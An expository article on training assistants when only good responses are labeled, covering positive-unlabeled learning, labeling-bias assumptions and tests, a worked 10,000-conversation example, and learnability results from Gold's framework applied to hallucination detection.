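# Aligning models when only desirable behavior is reliably labeled

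## What the data look like when only good behavior is labeled

Developers turn a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, into an assistant by training it further on examples of how it should answer. Much practical work on alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend) happens in this further training, which depends on a record of which answers were good and which were bad. Often only the good answers are reliably labeled. A company may have thousands of answers that experts wrote, that users liked or that passed an automatic test, but no reliable collection of bad answers, and the rest of its logs may be unlabeled.

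Machine learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives examples from medicine and advertising. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors have found in a patient, but the patient may have others that nobody looked for. A person who did not click on an advertisement may still have found it interesting.

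### How developers train an assistant

The prompt is the text a user sends, and the response is what the model writes back. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers who view the model this way call it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps situations to probabilities over actions. Training makes some responses more probable and others less.

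The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. This requires no bad examples, but Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it also never shows the model what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second model, the reward model, which scores responses to prompts. It is trained to match human judgments, usually about which of two responses is better. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and a policy that changes too much can produce responses that score well without being good.

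Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this sequence to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and it became the standard recipe. Lambert puts the data at roughly 10,000 written examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 have more stages, and for mathematics and programming an automatic check often replaces the reward model.

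In the standard method, people compare two responses and pick the better one, so the developer pays for information about worse behavior as well as better. Learning from cheaper data is harder because nobody has made these comparisons.

A positive is a desirable response or conversation, and a negative is an undesirable one, whether or not anyone has labeled it. An unlabeled example is one that nobody has judged. It may be a negative or a hidden positive, which is a positive that nobody has labeled.

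### Where the good labels come from

Written demonstrations are the cleanest source of good labels. An expert, or more often now a stronger model, writes a good response to each prompt. Bad labels are missing because nobody commissioned bad responses. A writer couldn't easily supply a representative set of them anyway, since a response can go wrong in more ways than anyone would think to write down. Even the good labels need some checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checking, reports errors in about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

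User reactions are far more plentiful in principle, but in practice most people press no feedback button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers through about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant and found a thumbs up or down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. They attributed this to developers having little motivation to interrupt their work. A participant in the interview study *Feedback by Design* (2026) said, "I don't give AI feedback, not as frequently." Others said they struggled to put into words what had gone wrong.

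Explicit disapproval is rarer still. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. Users repeated a question more than 10,000 times in the same sessions, which hints that they were often dissatisfied without clicking dislike.

A model's developer could infer the bad labels from such behavior to some extent, but people also repeat themselves or complain for reasons other than a bad response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two of these reasons, poorly written prompts and refusals by the model. Refusals matter most for alignment, since a user may resent a correct refusal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues built a reward model from heart reactions at Meta, and it sometimes penalized valid refusals. Nam and colleagues add that a developer can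 be frustrated by a correct answer and pleased with a subtly wrong one.

Other models do not reliably find the bad responses either. Hong and colleagues gave 26 language models equal numbers of responses that had pleased and displeased real users. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89.1% of the pleasing responses and 61.5% of the displeasing ones. DeepSeek V3 recognized only 11.6% of the displeasing ones. A reward model that the same team trained on about 17,000 real reactions, half of them negative, did better, at 72.4%. Developers of a service with enormous traffic can therefore collect enough dislikes to be useful, which puts them in a better position than most, although they still only have dislikes from people who choose to click.

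A user copying a response is decent evidence that the response was good, but the absence of a copy means little. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a satisfied user may read a response without copying it. They also note that people copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it.

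The remaining source is transcripts that passed a check, which are now routinely used to train agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). The developer runs a model on many tasks, keeps the runs that succeed and fine-tunes on those. In a typical case, described in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the team kept 6,548 runs whose code passed the test suite. One round of fine-tuning on them raised the model's score on a standard set of programming problems from about 11% to about 20%. *Marathoner* (2026) reports the same procedure on a larger scale, with 40,820 runs that passed every unit test. If each of its three software set-ups attempted each of 53,000 tasks once, the check removed about three quarters of the runs.

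Even when failed runs are labeled "failed", those labels are less useful for identifying bad behavior than they seem, for two reasons.

The check can reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-judge 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had marked incorrect. The models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and the team read 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one. The checker's mistakes usually came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

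A failed run can also consist mostly of good work. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, examined agent runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes. They then trained a model only on 5,000 failed runs. The share of problems it solved rose from 7% to about 28%, compared with 30.9% for a model trained on 5,000 successful runs.

How well the positive-unlabeled picture fits depends on whether a check tends to reject good work or accept bad work. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they miss between 7% and 14% of correct answers. A pass is then a trustworthy good label, and a failure is best treated as no label. Unit tests and model judges tend to err by accepting wrong work. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from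 SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a persistent attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed the tests. With such checks, the good labels need an audit first.

### Ten thousand conversations

In an invented example, a company has a log of 10,000 conversations with its assistant. Half are everyday questions about topics like recipes or spreadsheets, and half are sensitive requests about topics like medication or legal disputes. In each half, 3,000 conversations are acceptable and 2,000 are not. Users have a single button, "good answer", and they press it for 1,500 of the 6,000 acceptable conversations. For simplicity, nobody presses it for an unacceptable one.

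| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked good | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Unmarked | 4,500 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The class prior, written π, is the share of the log that is positive, which is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 0.6. The label frequency, written c, is the share of positives that received a label, which is 1,500 out of 6,000, or 0.25. The company knows neither value because it sees only the right-hand column.

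Now suppose it treats every unmarked example as bad and trains a classifier, a model that sorts examples into two classes, on those labels. More than half of the examples in the "bad" class, 4,500 of 8,500, are good. Bekker and Davis call the assumption that unmarked examples are bad the "most naive" one, but add that people often make it because it lets them use ordinary two-class methods.

If users mark one in four acceptable responses at random, whatever the subject, and 90% of responses to password-reset questions are acceptable, then users mark 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% of those responses. Real users are seldom this even-handed, but the simplified case shows the problem. A classifier that has learned the marks perfectly gives each password response a 22.5% chance of being good and, with the usual cutoff of 50%, classifies it as bad. It also rejects kinds of response that are always acceptable,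 since users mark only 25% of those. No response can reach the cutoff, and more data of the same sort will not change that, because the classifier already predicts the marks correctly.

Accuracy is misleading when unmarked conversations are counted as bad. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 conversations are acceptable, but only 1,500 are marked good. A classifier that calls every conversation bad agrees with the marks on 8,500 of them and scores 85%. A classifier that picks out exactly the 6,000 acceptable conversations agrees on 1,500 good ones and 4,000 bad ones, and scores only 55%.

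If the marking is random, the cutoff is easy to correct. A kind of response that is acceptable half the time gets marked 12.5% of the time, so the cutoff should be 12.5%. This is half the label frequency, the value Bekker and Davis give. They also note that the scores are already in the right order, since kinds of response that are acceptable more often still score higher.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the error does harm even in reinforcement learning, where what mostly matters is which responses score higher than others. They took three datasets of rated responses, hid the ratings, simulated users who reacted to only some of the good responses, and trained reward models on the simulated reactions. When they treated every response without a reaction as bad, the models' scores accounted for 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. With their corrected method,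 the figures were 31%, 52% and 79%. Part of this gap comes from the shrinkage of scores just described, which lowers these figures even when the responses are ranked correctly. But the error also affected the policies trained against these models. A policy trained against the uncorrected reward model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, while one trained against the corrected model scored 0.93.

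These users were simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a live service, but they suggest that it grows as fewer good responses draw a reaction. On one dataset, the gap in explained variation was about 65 percentage points when a tenth of the good responses drew a reaction, and about 10 points when nine tenths did. The company in the example gets a reaction to one in four good responses, which is much closer to the case with the 65-point gap.

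### What to do with the unmarked conversations

The most cautious option is to leave the 8,500 unmarked conversations out of training. The company can fine-tune on the 1,500 marked ones, or it can use one-class learning, which uses only the marked examples to draw a boundary around good behavior. Neither approach can mislabel an unmarked good conversation as bad, but both discard 4,500 good conversations and any information the log contains about bad ones. The loss may be modest. When Slinko and colleagues added failed runs to the successful ones and trained only on steps that a second model had not judged harmful, the share of problems solved rose from 30.9% to 32.2%.

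Treating the unmarked conversations as bad gives the model something to contrast with the good ones, and it can be reasonable when few of the unmarked conversations are good. If the company's check had caught 90% of the acceptable conversations, 5,400 would be labeled and only 600 of the remaining 4,600, or 13%, would be good. Many developers could accept that much error, but the approach is hard to defend when 53% of the unmarked conversations are good.

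The alternative, positive-unlabeled learning proper, uses all the data and models the unmarked conversations as a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 password responses, 900 are acceptable and users mark 225 of those, which leaves 675 acceptable ones among the 775 unmarked. An unmarked password response is therefore 87% likely to be acceptable, and training can count it mostly as a positive. For a kind of response that is acceptable one time in ten, the same calculation gives 8%.

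It also requires the label frequency, which the log does not contain. The calculation assumed that users mark one in four acceptable conversations, but the same 1,500 marks could equally come from 2,000 acceptable conversations if users mark three in four. In that case, only 500 of the 8,500 unmarked conversations would be good, and treating all 8,500 as bad would be nearly right. Bekker and Davis note that labels can be scarce because there are few positives or because labelers are reluctant to label them. The counts are the same either way, so the company has to learn something about how users come to mark conversations.

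## Establishing how the labels were assigned

The company needs to describe the process that determines which acceptable conversations get marked. Let x be everything the log records about a conversation, such as its text, topic and date. Let y be 1 if the conversation is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and let s be 1 if a user marked it "good answer" and 0 otherwise. The company observes x and s, but not y.

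Since users never mark an unacceptable conversation, what remains unknown is how likely an acceptable one is to get a mark. This is the labeling propensity:

e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

The bar means "given", so this is the probability that an acceptable conversation with features x is marked. The label frequency c is the average of e(x) over all acceptable conversations.

### What the propensity may depend on

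Most PU methods assume that labels are "selected completely at random" (SCAR), which means that every positive has the same chance of a label, or e(x) = c for every x. A company can ensure this by having reviewers read a random quarter of the log and storing only their approvals, which gives every acceptable conversation a one-in-four chance of a label. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a similar case in medicine, where doctors test ill and healthy patients but may file only the positive results. The labels then satisfy SCAR only if the doctors choose whom to test without regard to symptoms.

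If labels come from a voluntary button, the labeled examples may not be a random sample of the desirable ones. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) say that most positive-unlabeled data have some selection bias, for instance because people label the positives that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive.

The weaker assumption, "selected at random" (SAR), lets e(x) vary only with the recorded features. Suppose the company's users mark 40% of acceptable everyday conversations but only 10% of acceptable sensitive ones, perhaps because few people want to draw attention to a chat about their medication. If the marking depends only on the topic, which the log records, SAR holds but SCAR does not.

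Selection can also depend on something the log doesn't record. One programmer runs the suggested code, sees it work and presses the button, while another gets the same code and saves it for later. If u stands for what the user did next, then P(s = 1 | x, y = 1, u) changes with u even when x stays the same. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, consider modeling impossible here unless the missing variables become available. That seems too strong. Each response still has a single marking rate, averaged over everyone who receives it, and a correction based on that rate works until the rate changes. If the company adds the button to its phone app, for example, marks on the same responses may double without any change in their quality.

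Terminology varies between papers. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) uses "selected not at random" for any departure from SCAR, including marking that depends only on recorded features.

### The Elkan-Noto identity

SCAR is popular because of a short result that Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved:

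P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 and y = 1 | x), because only positives get labels

= P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) · P(y = 1 | x), by the definition of conditional probability

= c · P(y = 1 | x), because SCAR makes the propensity constant

An ordinary classifier can learn the left-hand side, since it only has to distinguish marked conversations from unmarked ones. The right-hand side is the probability that a conversation is acceptable, multiplied by c, so dividing the classifier's outputs by c gives the probability the company wants. Because c is constant under random marking, the uncorrected scores already rank conversations correctly, and the right cutoff for them is half the label frequency.

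Elkan and Noto illustrated the result with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points on a plane. They labeled a fifth of the positives, trained a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled points, and rescaled its outputs. The resulting boundary closely matched the one learned from fully labeled data wherever both classes had many points.

Unlike ranking, rescaling requires the classifier to output accurate probabilities. Elkan and Noto note that logistic regression usually does this, while decision trees and support vector machines need an extra correction step.

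### One dataset or two

The company's log is a single dataset, only part of which is marked. Researchers call this the one-sample or single-training-set setting. In the two-sample or case-control setting, the positives and the unlabeled data are collected separately. The company would be in this setting if it paid experts to write 1,500 good responses and then drew 8,500 conversations at random from its traffic.

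The two settings leave different mixtures in the unlabeled data. A random draw mirrors the population, so 60% of the 8,500 conversations, or 5,100, would be acceptable. In the one-sample log, the share is only 52.9%, because the marks have already taken 1,500 acceptable conversations out of the unlabeled pile. In general, the share is

π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

where the top counts the positives without a label and the bottom counts everything without a label. With π = 0.6 and c = 0.25, this is 0.45 / 0.85.

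Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that methods designed for two samples lose considerable accuracy on one-sample data, a problem mostly overlooked in published comparisons. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, explain why. Such a method has no labeled negatives, so it estimates the classifier's errors on negatives indirectly. It computes the errors as if the whole unlabeled pile were negative, then subtracts the part due to hidden positives. If the company sets π to 0.6, the method subtracts enough for 5,100 good conversations when the pile holds only 4,500, so the bad ones count as 3,400 instead of 4,000.

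The fix is to compute the first quantity over all 10,000 conversations, including the marked ones. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk found that this choice matters most when half or more of the positives have labels. The company has labels for one in four, so its error is moderate. The error would be severe if the labels came from an automatic check that passes 90% of good work, because only 13% of the remaining work would be good, compared with 60% in the population.

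Elkan and Noto point out that the one-sample setting also provides more information. When a company buys demonstrations, its budget determines how many there are, so their number can't be used to estimate how common good responses are in the log.

For demonstrations, SCAR instead requires the experts' responses to resemble a random draw from the acceptable responses in the log. Experts may well write in their own style, and a classifier trained on their work could learn to recognize that style rather than quality.

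### When users mark some kinds of good answer more than others

SCAR can fail even if users treat all conversations of one kind alike. Kumar and Lambert illustrate this with positives of two subtypes, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Suppose the subtypes appear in a ratio of 30:70 among the labeled positives. SCAR can hold if the ratio among the unlabeled positives is also 30:70, but not if it is 80:20. In the 80:20 case, with 1,000 positives in each group, 300 of the first subtype are labeled and 800 are not, so 27% of that subtype got a label, compared with 78% of the second.

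The company's log has the same problem once users mark everyday and sensitive conversations at different rates:

| | Acceptable, marked | Acceptable, unmarked | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Sensitive | 300 | 2,700 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The ratio of everyday to sensitive conversations is 80:20 among the marked ones and 40:60 among the hidden positives. The totals have not changed, so π is still 0.6 and c is still 0.25.

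Only the last step of the Elkan-Noto derivation uses SCAR. Without SCAR, the marking rate is e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), and dividing by c no longer recovers the probability that a conversation is acceptable. Users mark 24% of everyday conversations and 6% of sensitive ones. Dividing these rates by 0.25 gives estimates that 96% of everyday conversations and 24% of sensitive ones are acceptable, but the true figure is 60% for each.

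The scores can also rank responses in the wrong order. One type of sensitive response is acceptable 90% of the time but is marked only 9% of the time. An everyday type that is acceptable only 30% of the time is marked 12% of the time, so it ranks higher. If the company used these scores to choose conversations for fine-tuning, it would discard much of its best material on medication and legal disputes.

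A reward model is less distorted if the propensity depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning mostly compares responses to the same prompt, and a propensity that is equal for all of them doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when users are more likely to mark some kinds of response to a prompt than others, such as long answers rather than short ones, or compliance rather than a correct refusal.

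Uneven marking also does less harm to the ranking if it favors the clearest positives. Bekker and Davis's survey uses the term "probabilistic gap assumption" for the case where conversations whose features make them more likely to be acceptable also have a higher propensity. The marking rate is the product of these two probabilities, so it ranks conversations correctly when they rise together, although the rescaled probabilities are still wrong. The assumption would hold if people clicked more often on obvious successes, but not if they avoided the button on sensitive topics.

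### Two explanations for the same log

Within a single topic, too, a low rate of marks can mean either that few answers are good or that users rarely mark the good ones. In the company's log, perhaps 96% of everyday conversations and 24% of sensitive ones are acceptable, and users mark a quarter of the acceptable ones regardless of topic. Or perhaps 60% of each are acceptable, and users mark 40% of the acceptable everyday conversations and 10% of the acceptable sensitive ones. If the log recorded only topics and marks, it would be the same in both cases. The overall class prior and label frequency are also the same, so knowing either would not show which explanation is correct.

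In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) group conversations by topic and treat a wide spread in feedback rates between topics as direct evidence of selection bias. They are writing about services that offer both a thumbs up and a thumbs down. When only good answers can be marked, a wide spread may just reflect real differences in answer quality.

A second button still leaves the labels ambiguous if satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, reports that 75.7% of the ratings in its October 2024 sample were thumbs up, and cautions that the raters are self-selected. If 95% of all responses had satisfied their users, dissatisfied users would have been about six times as likely to click. If only half had satisfied them, satisfied users would have been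 about three times as likely to click.

Morandi and Viswanathan found the same ambiguity when they simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset. Without outside information about how often people click, their statistical models missed the true share of satisfactory responses by 22 to 33 percentage points, because many combinations of quality and click rates fitted the counts equally well.

### Testing for SCAR

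If SCAR holds, the labeled positives look like a random draw from all positives. Teisseyre and colleagues built a test on this property. It needs the class prior as an input and works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones.
2. Take the highest-scoring unlabeled examples as the presumed hidden positives, stopping when they and the labeled examples together make up a share π of the data.
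3. Measure how far the features of the labeled examples differ from those of this whole presumed positive set.
4. Hand out artificial labels at random within the set, measure the difference again, and repeat this 300 times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the artificial ones.

They tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions for each feature and adds these gaps across features.

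They tried the test on four tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of which contained conversations. With this statistic, it kept false alarms within the intended 5% on all seven. Its ability to detect uneven labeling varied much more. When the propensity depended on a single feature, the test rejected SCAR 24% to 100% of the time under a weaker dependence and 57% to 100% of the time under a stronger one. Setting the class prior too high often produced false alarms, because the presumed positive set then included many negatives.

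Failing to reject SCAR is weak evidence that it holds, mainly because of the test's second step. The proof that the highest-scoring unlabeled examples are the most likely positives assumes SCAR. When labeling is uneven, the classifier learns the labelers' preferences and picks hidden positives that resemble the labeled ones.

Suppose the company's classifier detects only the topic and scores every everyday conversation above every sensitive one. To find 4,500 hidden positives, the test takes all 3,800 unmarked everyday conversations and then 700 sensitive ones. Everyday conversations then make up 83% of the presumed positive set and 80% of the marked conversations, but only 50% of all acceptable conversations. With 10,000 conversations, the test would detect the three-point gap between 83% and 80%. With 1,000 conversations and 150 marks, it usually would not, even though users mark everyday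 conversations four times as readily as sensitive ones.

A rejection of SCAR is more informative, if the class prior is about right. Teisseyre and colleagues consider it more serious to miss a departure from SCAR than to report one that isn't there, since methods that allow for uneven labeling still work when labeling is even. But those methods can be less accurate in that case. When labeling was random, a typical one reached 71.8% accuracy on a set of images, compared with 81.0% for a simpler method that assumed SCAR.

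A later test does not require knowing the class prior. He, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior*, build several presumed positive sets, each with a different limit on the expected share of negatives. They test SCAR on every set, with a stricter threshold to account for the repeated testing. In their experiments, the procedure reliably distinguished SCAR from SAR. This helps a company that does not know π, but the two explanations of the company's log give the same π, so the test could not distinguish them if topic were the only feature.

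The company can find out whether sensitive conversations really are worse, or whether users just mark them less often, by reading a few of the unmarked ones. If users just mark them less often, about 29 of 50 randomly chosen unmarked sensitive conversations should be acceptable. If the conversations really are worse, the expected number is about 10. Most developers can afford to have someone qualified judge 50 conversations carefully, and this company would learn more from that than from either test.

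### Questions to ask of a labeling process

- **Who could label?** A button that some users never see gives their conversations no chance of a mark. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found that hard-to-find entry points and unclear wording were common problems. The ratings may also come from few people. The 200 or so that Nam and colleagues counted came from about 120 conversations, so roughly two thirds or more of the 372 developers gave none.
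- **What prompted them?** A request shown after randomly chosen responses comes closer to SCAR than a button people press when something delights them, although people can still ignore the request.
- **Which topics or kinds of response do they skip?** Sensitive subjects and correct refusals are good places to look first.
- **Does the log record what they reacted to?** If users judge code by running it, the result of the run belongs in the data.
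- **Did the labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same collection?** The answer decides whether the unlabeled share of positives is 60% or 52.9% in a case like the company's.
- **Has the process changed?** A redesigned button or a new group of users can alter the marking rate from one month to the next.
- **Can a bad response get a label?** Every formula above assumes that it cannot, so it is worth checking a random sample of the marked conversations as well.

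## Whether good examples can settle the rule at all

Even if the company trusts its 1,500 marks completely, it still has to infer a rule that separates acceptable conversations from unacceptable ones. The correct rule accepts all 1,500 marked conversations, but so does a rule that accepts everything. More marks won't help the company choose between them, since both rules accept every conversation that users could mark. Whether a learner can distinguish the two rules depends on which rules it considers possible and whether it also has unlabeled data.

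### When a larger set can never be ruled out

In 1967, E. Mark Gold posed the problem as a game about languages, where a language is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the target. An adversary reveals the members of the target one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target. It never sees a non-member, and nobody tells it whether a guess was right.

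Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the target is the multiples of 4. The adversary reveals 8, then 24, then 12. The 8 rules out the multiples of 3. But the multiples of 1 and the multiples of 2 both include every multiple of 4, so no example can rule out either set.

The learner can still succeed by always guessing the smallest set that fits, which is the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. It guesses the multiples of 8 after the first two examples and the multiples of 4 after the third, and its guess never changes again. This works for every target in the list because the adversary must eventually reveal the base number.

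Guessing the smallest set fails for other lists of candidates. The following example simplifies one with arithmetic progressions in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). One candidate is the set of all integers, and the others are "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up" and so on. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and onward until the learner guesses "0 and up", which it must eventually do in case that is the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then reveals −2, and so on forever. This process reveals every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that set.

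In 1980, Dana Angluin showed exactly which lists allow a learner to succeed. Every candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate on the list contains in full. For the multiples of 4, the number 4 is a tell-tale. In the second example, the set of all integers has none, because any finite set of integers fits inside "−n and up" for a large enough n. Few lists of interest pass this test. Even the regular languages, the sets that very simple machines can recognize, fail it.

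### Random examples and approximate answers

Gold's learner faces an adversary and has to be exactly right. In 1987, Balas Natarajan studied a more forgiving version, in which the good examples are a random sample of the positives and the learned rule only has to be approximately right. The rule still has to work on the whole population, including negatives the learner never saw, and it must never accept a negative.

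A cautious learner can accept only what every candidate rule that fits the examples would accept. If the candidates are rectangles on a plane, this region is the smallest rectangle around the examples, and it approaches the true rectangle as examples accumulate. If each candidate accepts everything on one side of a straight line, the region is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the examples, and no fixed number of examples is enough to bring it close to the true rule for every population.

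To see why, suppose a million kinds of conversation are points on a circle, so that a straight line can reject any one kind and accept the rest. The company's 1,500 good examples cover at most 1,500 kinds. In the first case, all million kinds are good and equally common, so a learner that rejects unfamiliar kinds is wrong about almost all traffic. In the second, a single kind is bad and makes up half the traffic, while the other half is spread evenly over the good kinds. The good examples look practically the same in both cases. A learner that accepts unfamiliar kinds, as it must to do well in the first case, will almost certainly accept the bad kind in the second and be wrong about half the traffic.

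The general condition relies on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A learner with both good and bad labels can learn any class with a finite VC dimension. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) restate the stricter condition for learning from good examples alone in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. The dimension must stay finite even after adding every rule that accepts exactly what several rules in the class all accept. Rectangles meet this condition because the overlap of two rectangles is another rectangle. Rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line do not, because their overlaps can be polygons with any number of sides.

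Natarajan conjectured that his condition would still hold for learners that may sometimes accept a negative. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this and found the correct condition for learners that must choose a rule from the original class. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) proved in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that, for some classes, the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether such a learner can succeed without randomness. These restrictions hardly matter to a developer, who can use any classifier that works.

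According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026), a learner that receives positive examples can learn more classes if it can also ask whether examples of its own choosing are positive. The company could do something similar by choosing which conversations its reviewers judge.

### Recognizing bad answers and producing good ones

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied Gold's game to hallucinations, a language model's fluent but false statements. The target is now the set of correct statements. A detector sees correct statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any particular statement. The detector has to settle on the right answer about whether everything the model can produce is correct.

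They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the target, the set of correct statements, in Gold's game. One direction is straightforward, because a learner that has identified the target can search all possible statements for one that the model produces and the target lacks.

For the other direction, suppose a working detector exists. The learner runs it on each candidate set as if that set were a model's output. The learner rules out a candidate that lacks a correct statement once that statement appears. A candidate that contains all the correct statements and some false ones counts as a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rejects it. The first candidate on the list that passes both checks is the target. A detector would therefore solve Gold's problem, which is unsolvable for most lists.

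Karbasi and colleagues offer the multiples of integers as a list that allows no detector. This is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor identifies the target, but it does not affect their theorem. The second list of integers is a valid example.

A detector that also receives labeled errors can report a hallucination whenever the model can produce a known error, and this works for every countable list of candidates. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for RLHF. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes that the detector eventually receives a correct label for every possible statement. A real developer has a limited list of errors, and a model can avoid all of those while making others.

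Producing good answers is easier than recognizing bad ones. In the second list of integers, a generator can always output the next number above the largest it has seen, which belongs to the target no matter which candidate is the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every countable list of infinite sets, a generator can produce only new, valid strings from some point on. Their algorithm arranges candidates that fit the examples in a chain, each contained in the one before, and generates from a set far down the chain. After enough examples, the target is in the chain and contains every set further down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extended the result to generators that must complete a prompt supplied by the adversary.

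However, the generator may cover only a small part of the target. The one that counts upward never outputs a number below those it has seen. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes an extreme case, a model that only outputs "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. The paper proves that if a learner cannot identify the target, no generator of a broad type can eventually produce all the valid strings and no invalid ones. This type includes models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The result also holds when the examples are random rather than adversarial. Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings does not help if its output also has to stop changing. Adding labeled errors again removes this limit.

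For the company, this suggests that fine-tuning a model on good responses is a more modest goal than training a filter on them, because the model can stay close to its training examples while the filter has to classify any input it receives.

### How far these results reach

These theorems about success "in the limit" do not bound the number of examples needed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. After a million even-length strings, the learner still cannot be certain which is the target, because the next string might have odd length. A generator can avoid the problem by producing only even-length strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for any finite list of candidates, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for generation. Infinite lists have no such general guarantee. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025),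 in *Language Generation*, describe the general result as one about computability, which leaves open how many examples a learner would need in practice.

The impossibility results also use a standard of perfection, under which a detector fails if it misses a single false statement among infinitely many. A company might be content to know that fewer than one answer in a thousand is bad. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could determine if the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

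Prior knowledge also helps by shortening the list of candidates, since a learner can identify the target in any finite list, given enough time. Cognitive scientists have debated a similar question about children, who seem to learn a language without being told which sentences are wrong. Some conclude that an innate ability must keep children from settling on too broad a language. Johnson (2004) notes that many researchers see Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, although they disagree about what the theorem shows. A pretrained language model has already learned a lot about which answers people consider helpful or rude, so a few thousand good examples may be enough to pick out a sensible rule. But the examples cannot confirm that this prior knowledge is right, since a rule that is too broad would fit them equally well.

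### What unlabeled conversations add

Unlabeled data give the learner a reason to prefer a narrower rule. In the example with a million kinds of conversation, the learner could see from a brief look at the log that one kind made up half the traffic and never received a mark.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyzes a 2002 method that turns this into a procedure. The learner keeps the candidate rules that accept every labeled positive and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled examples. In the company's log, the rule that accepts everything accepts all 8,500 unmarked conversations, while the correct rule accepts only 4,500. A rule that rejects all conversations about medication would accept fewer still, but the learner discards it if users marked even one of those conversations.

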